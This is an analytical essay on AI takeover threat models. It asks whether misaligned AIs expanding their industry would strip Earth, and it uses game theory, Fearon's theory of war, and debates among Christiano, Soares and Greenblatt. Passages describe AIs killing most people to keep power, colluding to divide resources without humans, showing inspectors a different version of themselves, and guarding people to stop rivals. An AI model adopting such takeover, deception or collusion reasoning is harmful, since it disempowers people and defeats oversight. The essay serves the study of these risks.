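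Such borders would have to hold far from Earth. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argued that without enforceable property rights in unsettled star systems, only colonists who travel at the fastest pace they can sustain will stay near the frontier. In a mailing-list message that year, he added that property rights could only slow colonisation down, and that the resources needed to catch someone who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Sandberg notes that colonists in Hanson's model make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to work. Probes that fly straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few generations.

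A laggard can also catch up completely if growth ends before anyone takes its territory. If each AI has its own half of the Solar System and can't enter the other's, the one that waited a month fills its half a month late, and then they are equal again. If they compete for a single region instead, growth ends for both when the region is full, and the laggard keeps 48.6% of it. Forethought expects a similar pattern in technology, where a leading country eventually runs out of things to invent and the others catch up, unless it has already used its lead to take the resources they would need.

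Coefficient Giving describes the same possibilities for poor countries that adopt AI later than rich ones. In its central scenario, a ten-year lag leaves their average income after 25 years at about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. If growth then stays equally fast everywhere, the gap remains. If the boost from AI fades, it fades first in the rich countries, and the poor ones grow faster until the gap closes. Two rival AIs would differ from these countries because whichever was ahead could take unclaimed resources before the other caught up.

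### Would there be any rivals?

In his reply to Christiano, Soares said he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain an advantage large enough to make any conflict short. If Soares is right, the winner would soon be expanding alone and would lose almost nothing by waiting.

Even a weak rival, if not yet defeated, would increase what an AI loses by pausing. Suppose one AI is ten doublings ahead of another and has 99.9% of their combined industry. If it pauses for a month, its share falls by about 0.006 percentage points. That is tiny compared with the loss in an even race, but still more than three million times what a lone AI would lose. The leader could avoid the loss by disarming its rival before pausing.

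People might also build a new rival, as Soares warned, unless the AI guarded them. If the guards used 100 watts per person, guarding 8.2 billion people would take 0.8 terawatts, or 4% of the world's present energy use. In an even race, an AI that set aside 4% of its starting capacity would end up with 49% instead of 50%. After ten doublings, the guards would use less than 0.005% of the AI's energy. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that the guards could also look after people's homes and run the local equipment, which would reduce the extra energy needed for guarding.

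A new AI would also have trouble catching up if it grew only by building. Suppose people launched one with a single unit of industry when the first AI had 1,024. If both doubled at the same rate, the newcomer would never have more than a thousandth of the total. It would be more dangerous if it could break into the first AI's computers and take over existing factories. Soares doubted that an AI could easily build monitoring good enough to stop every attempt while people worked to get around it.

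An existing rival could make people more threatening to an AI by giving them chips or recruiting them as allies. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that an AI without full control might improve its chances of keeping power by killing most people. He also thinks that with more rogue AIs, one of them is more likely to benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. But rivalry could also protect some people, since an AI that still needs human allies has a reason not to kill them.

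## Could rival AIs agree to leave Earth alone?

Two rival AIs could both want Earth to stay habitable and still ruin it, because each would fall behind if it held back while the other didn't. Suppose they start out equal, their industries double every month, and sparing Earth delays an AI's expansion by a month. If only one AI spares Earth, it ends up one doubling behind, with half its rival's industry and so a third of the contested resources. Each cell of the table gives the first AI's share, then the second's.

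| | Second AI spares Earth | Second AI strips Earth |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI spares Earth** | 50% and 50%, Earth habitable | 33% and 67%, Earth ruined |
| **First AI strips Earth** | 67% and 33%, Earth ruined | 50% and 50%, Earth ruined |

An AI that cared only about its share would strip Earth whatever it expected its rival to do. It would get 67% instead of 50% if its rival held back, and 50% instead of 33% if its rival didn't. Holding back alone also wouldn't save Earth, because the rival's factories would still heat and pollute it.

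If both AIs hold back, though, each still gets half, a month late, and misses only 17 trillionths of the galaxies it could have reached. An AI that held back alone would lose a third of its share, about 20 billion times as much.

The game changes if the AIs value Earth highly. Let v be the value of a habitable Earth to each of them, in percentage points of the contested resources. If both hold back, each gets the equivalent of 50 + v. When v is less than 17, each would still do better by cheating, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When v is more than 17, neither would want to cheat a partner it trusted, but each would strip Earth if it expected the other to. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that two parties would have much trouble with a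 stag hunt, since they could solve it by talking.

An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for Earth is in a prisoner's dilemma with its rival, and talking alone won't resolve it. Slower growth weakens the incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it. If industry doubled every year, cheating would gain an AI 1.4 points instead of 17, but that is still more than a billion times what each AI loses when both hold back.

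### Why rivals might settle

Fearon asked why states fight at all, given that war is costly. Suppose two AIs have equal chances of winning a war for everything, and fighting would cost each of them a tenth of the prize. By fighting, each can expect 50% minus 10%, or 40%. Any division that gives the first AI between 40% and 60% is therefore better for both than war. In general, if the first side wins with probability p and the costs are c₁ and c₂, both prefer any division that gives the first side between

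**p − c₁ and p + c₂**

The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their two costs of fighting added together, so such a deal always exists if fighting costs anything. Fearon concludes that to explain war between rational sides, one has to show what stops them from reaching a deal or keeping to it.

Unlike a war, an industrial race needn't destroy anything the racers want. Two AIs each get half the resources whether they both strip Earth or both spare it, but they get them a month sooner if they strip it. If neither cares about Earth, they have no reason to agree to spare it. Fearon's argument gives rivals a strong reason to avoid war, but they have a reason to avoid a race only if it would waste effort, ruin something they value, or end in war.

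A treaty to prevent war could still protect Earth indirectly, but the AIs would have to fix their borders early and not redraw them as they grew. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory to states building superintelligence, says rational states should split what they are fighting over roughly in proportion to their military strength. If two AIs expected to divide the Solar System that way next year, each would have a strong reason to strip Earth this year to become stronger before the split.

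*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) recounts AI 2027, one of the best-known scenarios of an AI takeover. In it, the leading AI, built by a company called OpenBrain, either takes over the world alone or forms a coalition with its strongest Chinese rival and divides the world with it.

AIs might also be better than states at making promises that others can believe. An AI could let a rival examine its code and test copies of it in thousands of invented situations, while no government can give a rival that kind of access to its leaders' minds. Two AIs could also jointly build a third, write the treaty into its goals, and put it in charge of every factory on Earth. All of this is speculative. Researchers can't yet reliably read an AI's goals from its code, and an AI might hand over one version of itself for inspection while running another.

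Quick detection would make a treaty easier to keep, because the cheated AI could start stripping Earth too. If industry doubled every month, an AI that cheated for a month would end up with a 67% share. If its rival noticed and responded after a week, the cheater would get 54%, and after three days about 52%. But if industry doubled every week, a week of undetected cheating would be enough to get 67%. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating well within one doubling time. The threat of retaliation is believable because the cheated AI would gain by carrying it out, but retaliating would finish destroying the planet the treaty was meant to save.

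### Why they might race anyway

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. They may hide what they know about their own strength, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 illustrates the first. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew his own forces better, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 100%, and Russia refused to make real concessions. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

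An AI that had secretly designed a much faster-growing factory would be in Japan's position. It would expect to win more than half of the resources in a race, so it would demand more than half in a treaty. Showing its rival the design would let the rival copy it, but if it only described the factory's growth rate, the claim would sound like a bluff.

Fearon illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

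Peace between states needs no outside enforcer as long as the advantage of attacking first is smaller than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In the game at the start, the AI that strips Earth first gets 67% and the one that waits gets 33%, a difference of 33 points before rounding. If shares work like chances of victory, a treaty would therefore hold by itself only if the two AIs together would lose at least 33 points by racing, in war damage or in the value they place on Earth. Fearon thinks states have rarely, if ever, faced such a large first-strike advantage. He finds no sign that European leaders thought one side would always want to attack, even in July 1914, when they held extreme views on the benefits of attacking first. But those leaders had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons, and two AIs at the start of an expansion would have no such record to reassure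 them.

Fearon considers shifts in power a more common cause of war than first-strike advantages. A declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Suppose one AI's chance of winning a war will rise from p₁ now to p₂ next year. The other AI values each year's benefits δ times as much as the previous year's, and a war would cost it c, where 1 is the value of everything in dispute for one year. In Fearon's model, the weakening AI attacks now if

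**δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²**

If p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.6, c is 2 and δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.02, so the weakening AI attacks. If δ is 0.8 instead, the left side is negative and the weakening AI accepts the decline. The stronger AI could offer it everything for the first year, but one good year doesn't make up for worse terms in every later year, and those years matter more to a more patient AI. So although patience makes a lone AI more willing to wait a month for Earth's sake, it can make war more likely between rivals whose strength is changing.

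States have sometimes dealt with this problem by sharing the sources of power. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. Similarly, an AI that foresaw overtaking its rival could hand over factories or launch sites until the two were evenly matched again. This works less well when a single concession would greatly shift the balance of power. Stalin apparently considered some tiny Finnish islands necessary for defending Leningrad, but in 1939 Finland refused to give them up, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to demand more. The two countries then went to war. Handing over the only working space factory might shift the balance between AIs just as much.

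### A treaty that costs one side more

Sparing Earth might delay one rival far more than another. Suppose a treaty stops both AIs from growing on Earth after seven doublings. One already has factories that can copy themselves in space, so it keeps doubling every year. The other needs two more years to develop them, so it falls two doublings behind and ends up with a fifth of the total. Without the treaty, it could have kept growing on Earth during those two years.

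The AI that was ready for space could promise its rival half of the asteroids as compensation. By the time it had to hand them over, though, it would be about four times as large as its rival and could refuse. It would be safer to compensate the rival before the treaty took effect, for instance by sharing the design of the first AI's space factories.

Earth is hard to divide, because an AI can't preserve the climate of only half the planet. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could cause a war, but he finds this explanation less convincing than the other two, since the parties can usually compensate each other or draw lots. He cites the Louisiana Purchase, in which American military threats apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell. Powell (2006), a follow-up to Fearon's article, argues that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. If one AI wanted to turn Earth into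 a data centre and the other wanted to preserve life on it, they could toss a coin, but the loser would have to accept the result while it still had the means to fight.

An AI gains the most from cheating at the beginning. If two AIs have 100 units of industry each and one secretly adds 5 more, it ends up with 51.2% of their combined industry. If it adds the same 5 units after both have doubled ten times, its share rises by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. Early on, an AI could also hide a few extra factories among the many that people have already built. A treaty would therefore need its best inspections in the first months, when the AIs have had the least time to set them up.

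### One holdout

A treaty is harder to keep when more AIs have to join it. Suppose ten equal AIs double every month, and nine of them wait a month to spare Earth while the tenth strips it. The tenth ends up with 18% of the total instead of 10%, and the others with 9% each. The nine lose little, but Earth is ruined anyway. If each AI independently had a 95% chance of complying, two AIs would both comply 90% of the time, ten would all comply 60% of the time, and a hundred would almost never all comply.

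Binder makes this argument about governments that might want to ban automated factories. If one American state banned them, they would be built in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems. Binder concludes that some country would allow them, since doing so would make it vastly richer within a few years.

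That conclusion is strongest when many parties could defect and none can stop the others, but there may be only a few powerful AIs. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything. If those minds controlled every advanced chip factory, they could keep newcomers out much more easily than governments can police nearly two hundred countries.

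For rival AIs, most of the temptation to break the treaty would fade, though Binder also says that it never would. At a monthly doubling time, growing from today's energy use to the Sun's full output takes less than four years. Once the AIs have divided the Sun's energy and the galaxies, what each gives up by leaving Earth alone is tiny compared with what it has. The treaty therefore has to withstand strong temptation only during the expansion, rather than for billions of years.

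Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" describes a case in which restraint would keep failing over many generations. Colonists land at a star, build up its resources, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever lands first owns the star. Colonists who could grow a little more slowly at home but move outwards faster would pull ahead, and their descendants would form the new frontier. The process stops only when nobody can go any faster without dying out. By then, colonists at the frontier put so much into speed that, on average, only one of the seeds each star sends out survives to found a new colony. The expansion may also leave behind large regions full of resources that nobody stayed to use.

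Hanson assumes only that colonists differ in their values or can come to differ, that they act independently, and that the process goes on long enough for the fastest to take over the colonization front. They don't need to start out greedy. Two AIs deciding what to do with Earth over a few months don't meet the third condition, so his model applies less well to Earth than to interstellar colonization. Even there, an AI that copied its goals exactly into every probe might not meet the first condition.

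One of Hanson's results bears on the early years. He asked what the first colonists would do if they already had the values that selection would eventually favour. In the two cases he could solve, they would do best to wait until growth at home slowed before launching seeds for new colonies. The fastest settlers would therefore use up the opportunities for rapid growth near home before leaving. An AI that followed this strategy would have little reason to hurry into space while Earth's industry was still undeveloped.

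In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete for scarce resources with little coordination. AIs that signed a treaty early enough might escape that pattern. If they waited until their probes had left at nearly the speed of light, they could no longer call the probes back.

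### One AI or several?

Soares doubted that AIs would fight over resources for long, because a single AI might quickly gain a decisive advantage. *The polarity problem*, a draft on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, gives a reason to expect one. An AI with enough power to control much of the future would probably use that power to stop others from catching up, and would succeed if they weren't yet able to defend themselves.

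A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* reconstructed the case for such a sudden advantage. John von Neumann's brain ran on about 20 watts, so the electricity to run a million von Neumanns on equally efficient machines would cost about $1,000 an hour. An AI that could improve itself would use each improvement to make the next, until it approached the limits of physics. The commenter found most of this plausible but had seen the least support for the last step, that such an intelligence would act as one agent rather than many competing ones.

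Another commenter there predicted a slower change, with AI taking a little over three years to go from doing 20% of research and development to doing all of it, and then probably less than six months to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. A person who replied thought this was slow enough for several groups to compete. The commenter agreed that this was plausible, though "not more than 80% plausible", and could easily imagine just one group.

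*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that even the first human-level AI probably couldn't safely stop its rivals. Unless progress were very fast, it couldn't build tiny machines to destroy their chips. It would have to break into their computers, sabotage their projects, and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. Such an attempt could fail or set off a nuclear war.

Whether the leader would negotiate with its rivals depends largely on how its head start compares with the length of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition took six months and the leader were a year ahead, it could finish before anyone else began. If it were a month ahead, its rivals would be only slightly weaker when it tried to stop them, and it might prefer to negotiate.

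### A leader with time to spare

An AI with a long enough head start can leave Earth alone without a treaty and still stay ahead. The table assumes that two AIs double every month and that only the leader delays, by one month.

| Leader's head start | Share if the leader strips Earth | Share if the leader spares Earth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| 1 month | 67% | 50% |
| 2 months | 80% | 67% |
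| 3 months | 89% | 80% |
| 6 months | 98.5% | 97% |

The leader stays ahead if its head start is longer than the delay. How much it loses by waiting depends on how the AIs divide the prize. If they divide it by size, a leader three months ahead still gives up nine points. If the larger AI takes everything, as in a race to the stars where each side can see the other's launches, the same leader loses no stars to its rival because it is still larger after waiting, but a leader only two weeks ahead would lose them all because its rival would overtake it.

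To save Earth, the leader has to stay ahead and also make the follower stop stripping it, either by threatening it or by offering it a secure share. An AI three months ahead has eight times its rival's industry, and it could offer to let the follower keep its 11% in return for leaving Earth alone. The leader would then be able to enforce the agreement, which no one could do for the gunslingers in Fearon's example. The follower would have to believe that the leader would keep its word after growing even larger, so the leader might need to hand over something useful immediately.

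### Agreements without people

One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that several AIs could agree to split the universe and the gains from dismantling the biosphere, and leave humanity out of the negotiations. They could trade with each other unless their goals were directly opposed. The commenter who had put the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80% thought the AIs would very probably work together to take power from people. For people, it would be as if there were only one AI, whatever conflicts the AIs had among themselves. This commenter compared them to the colonial powers, and to the conquistadors within a single expedition, who fought one another constantly while they conquered other peoples.

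Others in the thread objected that AIs could trade with people too, especially if people had their own AI tools or the AIs had humanlike values. They also saw no obvious reason why AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with people, since coordination is hard for anyone. The colonial comparison shows that rivals who keep fighting each other can still overpower a third party, but it doesn't settle the question, because the conquistadors wanted what that third party had. AIs that mainly want the Sun and the galaxies would have less reason to unite against people, except during the first years, when almost everything they can use is on Earth.

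A deal among AIs could also help people who had no part in it. If two AIs fixed their borders in advance, the one that got Earth would lose very little by sparing it. But if that AI didn't care about people at all, it would strip the planet anyway, and the deal would only have decided which AI did so.

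## How strong a motive would be enough to spare Earth?

An AI that places no value on Earth will strip the planet even if it has no rivals, because sparing Earth always means giving up some resources. An AI that does value Earth will weigh that loss against its wish to keep the planet habitable. Let m be the strength of its motive, meaning the largest fraction of its eventual resources it would give up to keep Earth habitable. It spares Earth if m is greater than the fraction it would lose by doing so.

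| Situation | Delay | Motive needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lone AI keeps people as uploads | 2 days | 1 trillionth |
| Lone AI keeps people in shelters | 1 month | 17 trillionths |
| Lone AI keeps Earth habitable | 3 years | 0.6 billionths |
| Lone AI that discounts the future by 1% a year keeps Earth habitable | 3 years | 3% |
| One of two equal rivals keeps people in shelters | 1 month | 2.9% |
| One of two equal rivals keeps Earth habitable | 3 years | 78% |

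The first three rows assume a patient AI. The last two assume that industry doubles every year and that the other AI doesn't wait. The trillionth is Greenblatt's estimate from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In a discussion of those notes, he estimated that an AI would lose less than three years, and probably less than one, by leaving Earth intact and expanding more in space.

Uploading people may save less than the table indicates. In the same discussion, Greenblatt pointed out that an AI would have to round people up and scan them before they died, which might take about as long as moving them into shelters. He thought the AI could give up a thousand times less by uploading people than by keeping them physically alive, or no less.

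Christiano thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. A lone, patient AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources would easily spare Earth, since doing so would require less than a billionth. In an even race, the same motive would justify a delay of about 91 seconds.

A rival acting alone must also consider whether its sacrifice would work. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance that holding back will keep Earth habitable, its motive has to be ten times as strong as it would if success were certain. For a three-year delay, it would have to be willing to give up more than everything it has. Shelters are more promising because an AI can build them without its rival's cooperation, although it would have to defend them.

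Nobody knows how strong an AI's motive to spare Earth would be, even to the nearest power of ten. Suppose it has some motive, and that the motive's strength is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between a thousandth of a trillionth and 1. The chance that the motive is strong enough is then 72% for a lone AI that has to wait a month and 61% for one that has to wait three years. It is 10% for an AI that has a rival and has to wait a month. The range is arbitrary, but with any wide range, whether the AI has a rival matters much more than the exact length of the delay.

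### Is a tiny motive likely?

Christiano argued with Soares about this, using "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak beings exist and about what they want. He said people have a little of it towards cows, which they kill for gain but not for arbitrarily small gains. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI would have less than a trillionth of this kindness. He found it striking that they expected a million times less than in humans, the only smart minds anyone has seen.

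His main argument is that messy minds have many chances to be slightly kind. Suppose an AI has 1,000 separate preferences of equal weight, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a concern for weaker beings. The chance that at least one of them is such a concern is

**1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%**

That one preference would carry a thousandth of the total weight, more than a million times what a lone AI needs to spare Earth. But if a single accident of training shaped all 1,000 preferences, the chance would stay at one in a thousand. So the argument holds only if an AI's preferences are numerous and loosely related. Christiano added that training would hardly select against a motive this small, because acting on it takes almost no resources.

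As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky thought that human kindness came from a series of accidents. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours but couldn't keep exact track of them, and they understood other people partly through empathy. On this view, aliens might be kind 5% of the time, and AIs practically never. Christiano replied that if ten different things each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have their own sources of kindness. He added that AIs learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and that being kind to humans serves AIs well in training.

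He did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped people when they were not smart enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Enough of that training could remove kindness, but only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage. He could accept a chance of about 50%, or somewhat lower, that an AI would be kind, but not a chance near zero.

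Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in the right way, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI could satisfy the preferences of weak beings in many ways, and he thinks most of them would go badly for us. If it granted everyone's wishes, for example, only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It would also have to decide what a baby wants, and whether that includes growing up.

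He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If he could satisfy the preferences of all fish for $5, he might do it, but not if the same $5 could help them become wiser creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise have some use for human-like beings but prefer its own improved version to existing people. It would then spend a trillionth of its resources on the replacements.

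Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a related argument about reflection. He expected that if he thought about kindness long enough, he would stop giving special weight to beings who happened to be alive in 2022. An AI that started with something like human kindness might come to the same conclusion, or one of many stranger ones. Christiano answered that treating existing and merely possible beings alike is typical of utilitarians and very rare among everyone else. He didn't believe humanity would discard 99% of its kindness towards existing beings if it had time to reflect.

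Much of this disagreement is about how to help people well, but an AI can spare Earth without knowing how to do that. One participant asked Soares why someone afraid of ruining an alien species couldn't leave it alone. Leaving people alone on a habitable planet takes more of a lone AI's resources than the other options, but still less than a billionth. Christiano thought the difference between living people and stored copies mattered mainly if the AI would use only a trillionth of its resources for people. If it would use a billionth, he saw no need for anyone to die. Habryka's objection is harder to answer this way, because an AI that gives existing people no special weight has no reason to leave them alone.

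During the exchange, Soares came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would keep existing people around and warp them to its liking instead of killing them. He also considered adding a footnote to his predictions that everyone will die, to mention that an AI might store people's minds and run them later.

In a comment under his notes, Greenblatt said an AI is reasonably likely to end up slightly kind even if developers do no more alignment work than is commercially useful. Someone replied that alignment should then be fairly easy, since developers could amplify the kindness. That may not follow, because raising a motive from a billionth to a half would mean multiplying it by 500 million, and developers might not be able to detect a motive that weak.

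### Payment by others

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone else offered it something in return. In reply to a reader, Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his confidence rested on such trades and 40% on the AI intrinsically caring about people.

The simplest trade would be with an alien civilisation that the AI meets in space and that wants humans to survive. The AI could also make an acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants, because each expects the other to reason the same way. Its partner might be a distant civilisation that did align its AIs. The AI might also spare humans because it suspects that it is in a simulation run by someone who rewards AIs for sparing their makers.

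A buyer would have to offer a lone AI about a third of a galaxy to make a month's delay worthwhile, and about 12 galaxies for a delay of three years. A civilisation that owned billions of galaxies could easily give up either amount, so Greenblatt thinks it would be enough if a tiny fraction of such civilisations cared. He notes that others may have better uses for their resources. The AI would also have to take such trades seriously and be patient, since aliens might not hand over anything for billions of years. A buyer would need to offer nearly 300 million galaxies to compensate a rival that had fallen a month behind in an even race.

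Soares thought Greenblatt gave too high a probability to an outcome as specific as AIs selling copies of people to aliens. He also expected most versions of that outcome to involve what people would normally call death, because storing scanned minds could satisfy a buyer as well as keeping bodies alive, unless the buyer objected. Greenblatt replied to a similar point that keeping bodies alive takes few additional resources, and that it is natural not to upload people who would consider it death.

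A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* found the whole list much less convincing and put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. About 1% came from training, 1% from acausal trade with humans elsewhere and 5–10% from aliens. The aliens would have to care about these particular humans so much that a trillion other happy beings couldn't replace them.

### Does slight caring lead to a slight sacrifice?

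Even an AI that cares about people may not give anything up for them, because every use of a resource competes with every other use. The commenter who objected that a billionth of the universe could be an entire galaxy gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples.

Suppose an AI adds up the value of its galaxies and counts a living Earth as worth one galaxy. It will wait a month to spare Earth, because that loses only about a third of a galaxy on average, but it won't wait three years, which loses 12. If a thousand times as many galaxies were within reach, even a month's wait would lose about 330 galaxies, and the AI would strip Earth. So for this kind of AI, m gets smaller as the number of reachable galaxies grows.

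Another AI's satisfaction might rise with the logarithm of its resources. Losing 0.6 billionths of those resources would then lower its satisfaction by the same tiny amount whether it has 20 billion galaxies or 20 trillion. If a living Earth adds more satisfaction than that, the AI will spare Earth in either case.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to accept this kind of small loss, however many resources the AI ends up with. He agreed that an AI which cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive. But he thought that people often care in other ways, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this described humans well but described AIs trained by reinforcement learning poorly, since in that kind of training a system learns whatever behaviour earns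 reward. They did not agree on which kind of caring is more natural.

The commenter also argued that an AI with a weak preference for preserving Earth may not act on it throughout a long plan. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat randomly between options and would choose to preserve Earth one time in ten. If it makes the choice once, Earth has a 10% chance of surviving. If it reconsiders at six stages of its expansion, and Earth survives only if the AI chooses to preserve it every time, the chance is one in a million. An AI could avoid this by binding itself at the first stage, but it would need a reason to do so.

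Greenblatt accepts a version of this worry. Human organisations almost never act on tiny wishes unrelated to their other work, even when fulfilling them would take few resources, because arranging it is too much trouble. He thinks an AI directing a huge industrial expansion may be better at acting on such wishes, and considers it plausible but unlikely that one would care slightly about people and never act on it.

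If a tiny motive can be enough to spare Earth, tiny motives to do something else with it matter too. The commenter listed several that training might produce, such as making Earth beautiful, maximising obedience to the law, or creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant, and acting on any of them might kill everyone. Greenblatt replied that an AI could keep people alive somewhere else with few resources while it did what it liked with the planet, so people might survive even if Earth wasn't spared.

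### Could people bargain for Earth?

If an AI wouldn't spare Earth out of kindness, people might try to make a deal with it. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a buyer won't pay for something it can get for less elsewhere, so people would have little to offer except an agreement not to fight.

Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of the AI startup Mechanize, thinks an AI with different goals would more likely negotiate than exterminate people, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also doubts that any single AI will be strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise. He expects AIs to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property.

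An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that an AI might negotiate with people but argues that they would get less than they need. Neither side will accept less than it could have without a deal, so an AI that can remove people will leave them, at most, the resources it would spend or lose by removing them. Spreading dangerous pathogens or destroying food supplies would take far fewer resources than supporting everyone, and if the AI had spread widely, even all the world's nuclear weapons might not do enough damage to change this. People would also be asking for resources at the start of the expansion, when those resources matter most to the AI.

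Barnett argues that an AI would lose something by fighting and gain little. He suggests that people might live well on perhaps 0.01% of an AI-run economy, although he doesn't give this as his central estimate. That share is plausible once industry has doubled many times, but at the beginning, as the essay points out, people need far more than 0.01% of what exists.

The essay treats the early value of time as a weakness for people, but a war would also delay the AI. If people need 10 of the economy's 100 units of capacity and industry doubles every year, leaving them that capacity in a peace deal puts the AI 55 days behind. If the AI fights and wins, it takes all the capacity that survives, so a war that destroys 10 units also puts it 55 days behind. How much it values those 55 days makes no difference, because it loses them either way. It prefers peace if people can destroy more than they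 need, or if the war would hold up its factories for longer than 55 days.

People could threaten to destroy 10 units by wrecking their own farms and power stations, but they would starve if they did, so the AI might not believe them. It would have more reason to worry about damage to chip factories and machine tools, which would take longer to replace. It might also need human workers still, and it would lose their labour by fighting.

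The value of time matters if the AI could lose the war. A lone, patient AI would lose about 30 trillionths of its resources to a 55-day delay, so it should prefer peace if war adds a one-in-30-billion chance of total defeat. In an even race, an AI would lose about 5% of its share to the same delay, so it might fight unless war added more than a 5% chance of defeat. The more an AI values early time, the weaker people's position is. Peace has risks too, since people could build another AI, so these thresholds apply to how much riskier war is than peace.

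*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, gives the example of an AI that would almost certainly win a fight but would rather not risk it. The AI offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe and keeps the rest. By the same reasoning, if the risk of defeat is an AI's only reason to avoid a fight, this offer makes sense only if its chance of losing is at least one in a thousand. A much smaller chance would be enough for a patient AI to spare just Earth.

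An agreement would also have to last while the AI grew stronger. *AGI and War* describes how the incentives could change once machines do all the work. People would earn nothing from labour and live off their property, which is easier to steal than skills, and a conqueror would no longer lose a useful trading partner. The Forum essay suggests a dead man's switch, which would destroy some of the AI's resources if it broke the deal, but expresses doubt that either side could make a promise the other would trust.

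The AI also has less reason to break the deal as it grows. After ten doublings, people's fixed needs take up about a ten-thousandth of its capacity. Seizing that share would save the AI about an hour, which would gain a lone AI almost nothing. The agreement is therefore in most danger during the first few years, when people's needs still take up much of the AI's capacity and the AI may be growing too strong for them to punish. Keeping Earth habitable, unlike keeping people fed, demands more of the AI when industry starts to run out of room on the planet, probably long after people have lost the power to enforce any agreement.

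Some researchers think the opening years could be dangerous even if both sides would prefer peace. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War* applies Fearon's theory of war between states to humans and AIs, and finds both of his main causes of war especially likely. People can't easily measure an AI's abilities or understand its reasoning, and those abilities could jump suddenly. The paper recommends better measurement and limits on capability improvements. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law would trap people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. They think certain legal rights for AIs could reduce the risk.

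### Greenblatt's probabilities and Levin's objection

Greenblatt's estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over, and they are his judgements rather than results derived from data. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from kindness or payment, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because of an industrial race. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that the AIs have such a motive and that it is enough, which he rounds to 70%.

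He sees perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for people, which he thinks would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers his 20% estimate to about 15%. But in an even race with yearly doublings, an AI willing to give up exactly a thousandth of its resources would accept a delay of only about a day, so it would need a much stronger motive to spare Earth.

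AIs might also not want to expand quickly. Overall, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, which includes a 15% chance of extinction. When he adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to kill people, the chance of extinction rises to about 25%, and he expects about half of all people to die on average.

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that small motives exist. Replacing it with the sceptical reader's 10–15% lowers the chance that small motives exist and are enough from 68% to between 8% and 12%. Doubling the 20% chance that they are not enough would lower the 68% only to 51%. The disagreement over whether AIs would care at all therefore matters more than most of the uncertainty about delays, as long as there is no race.

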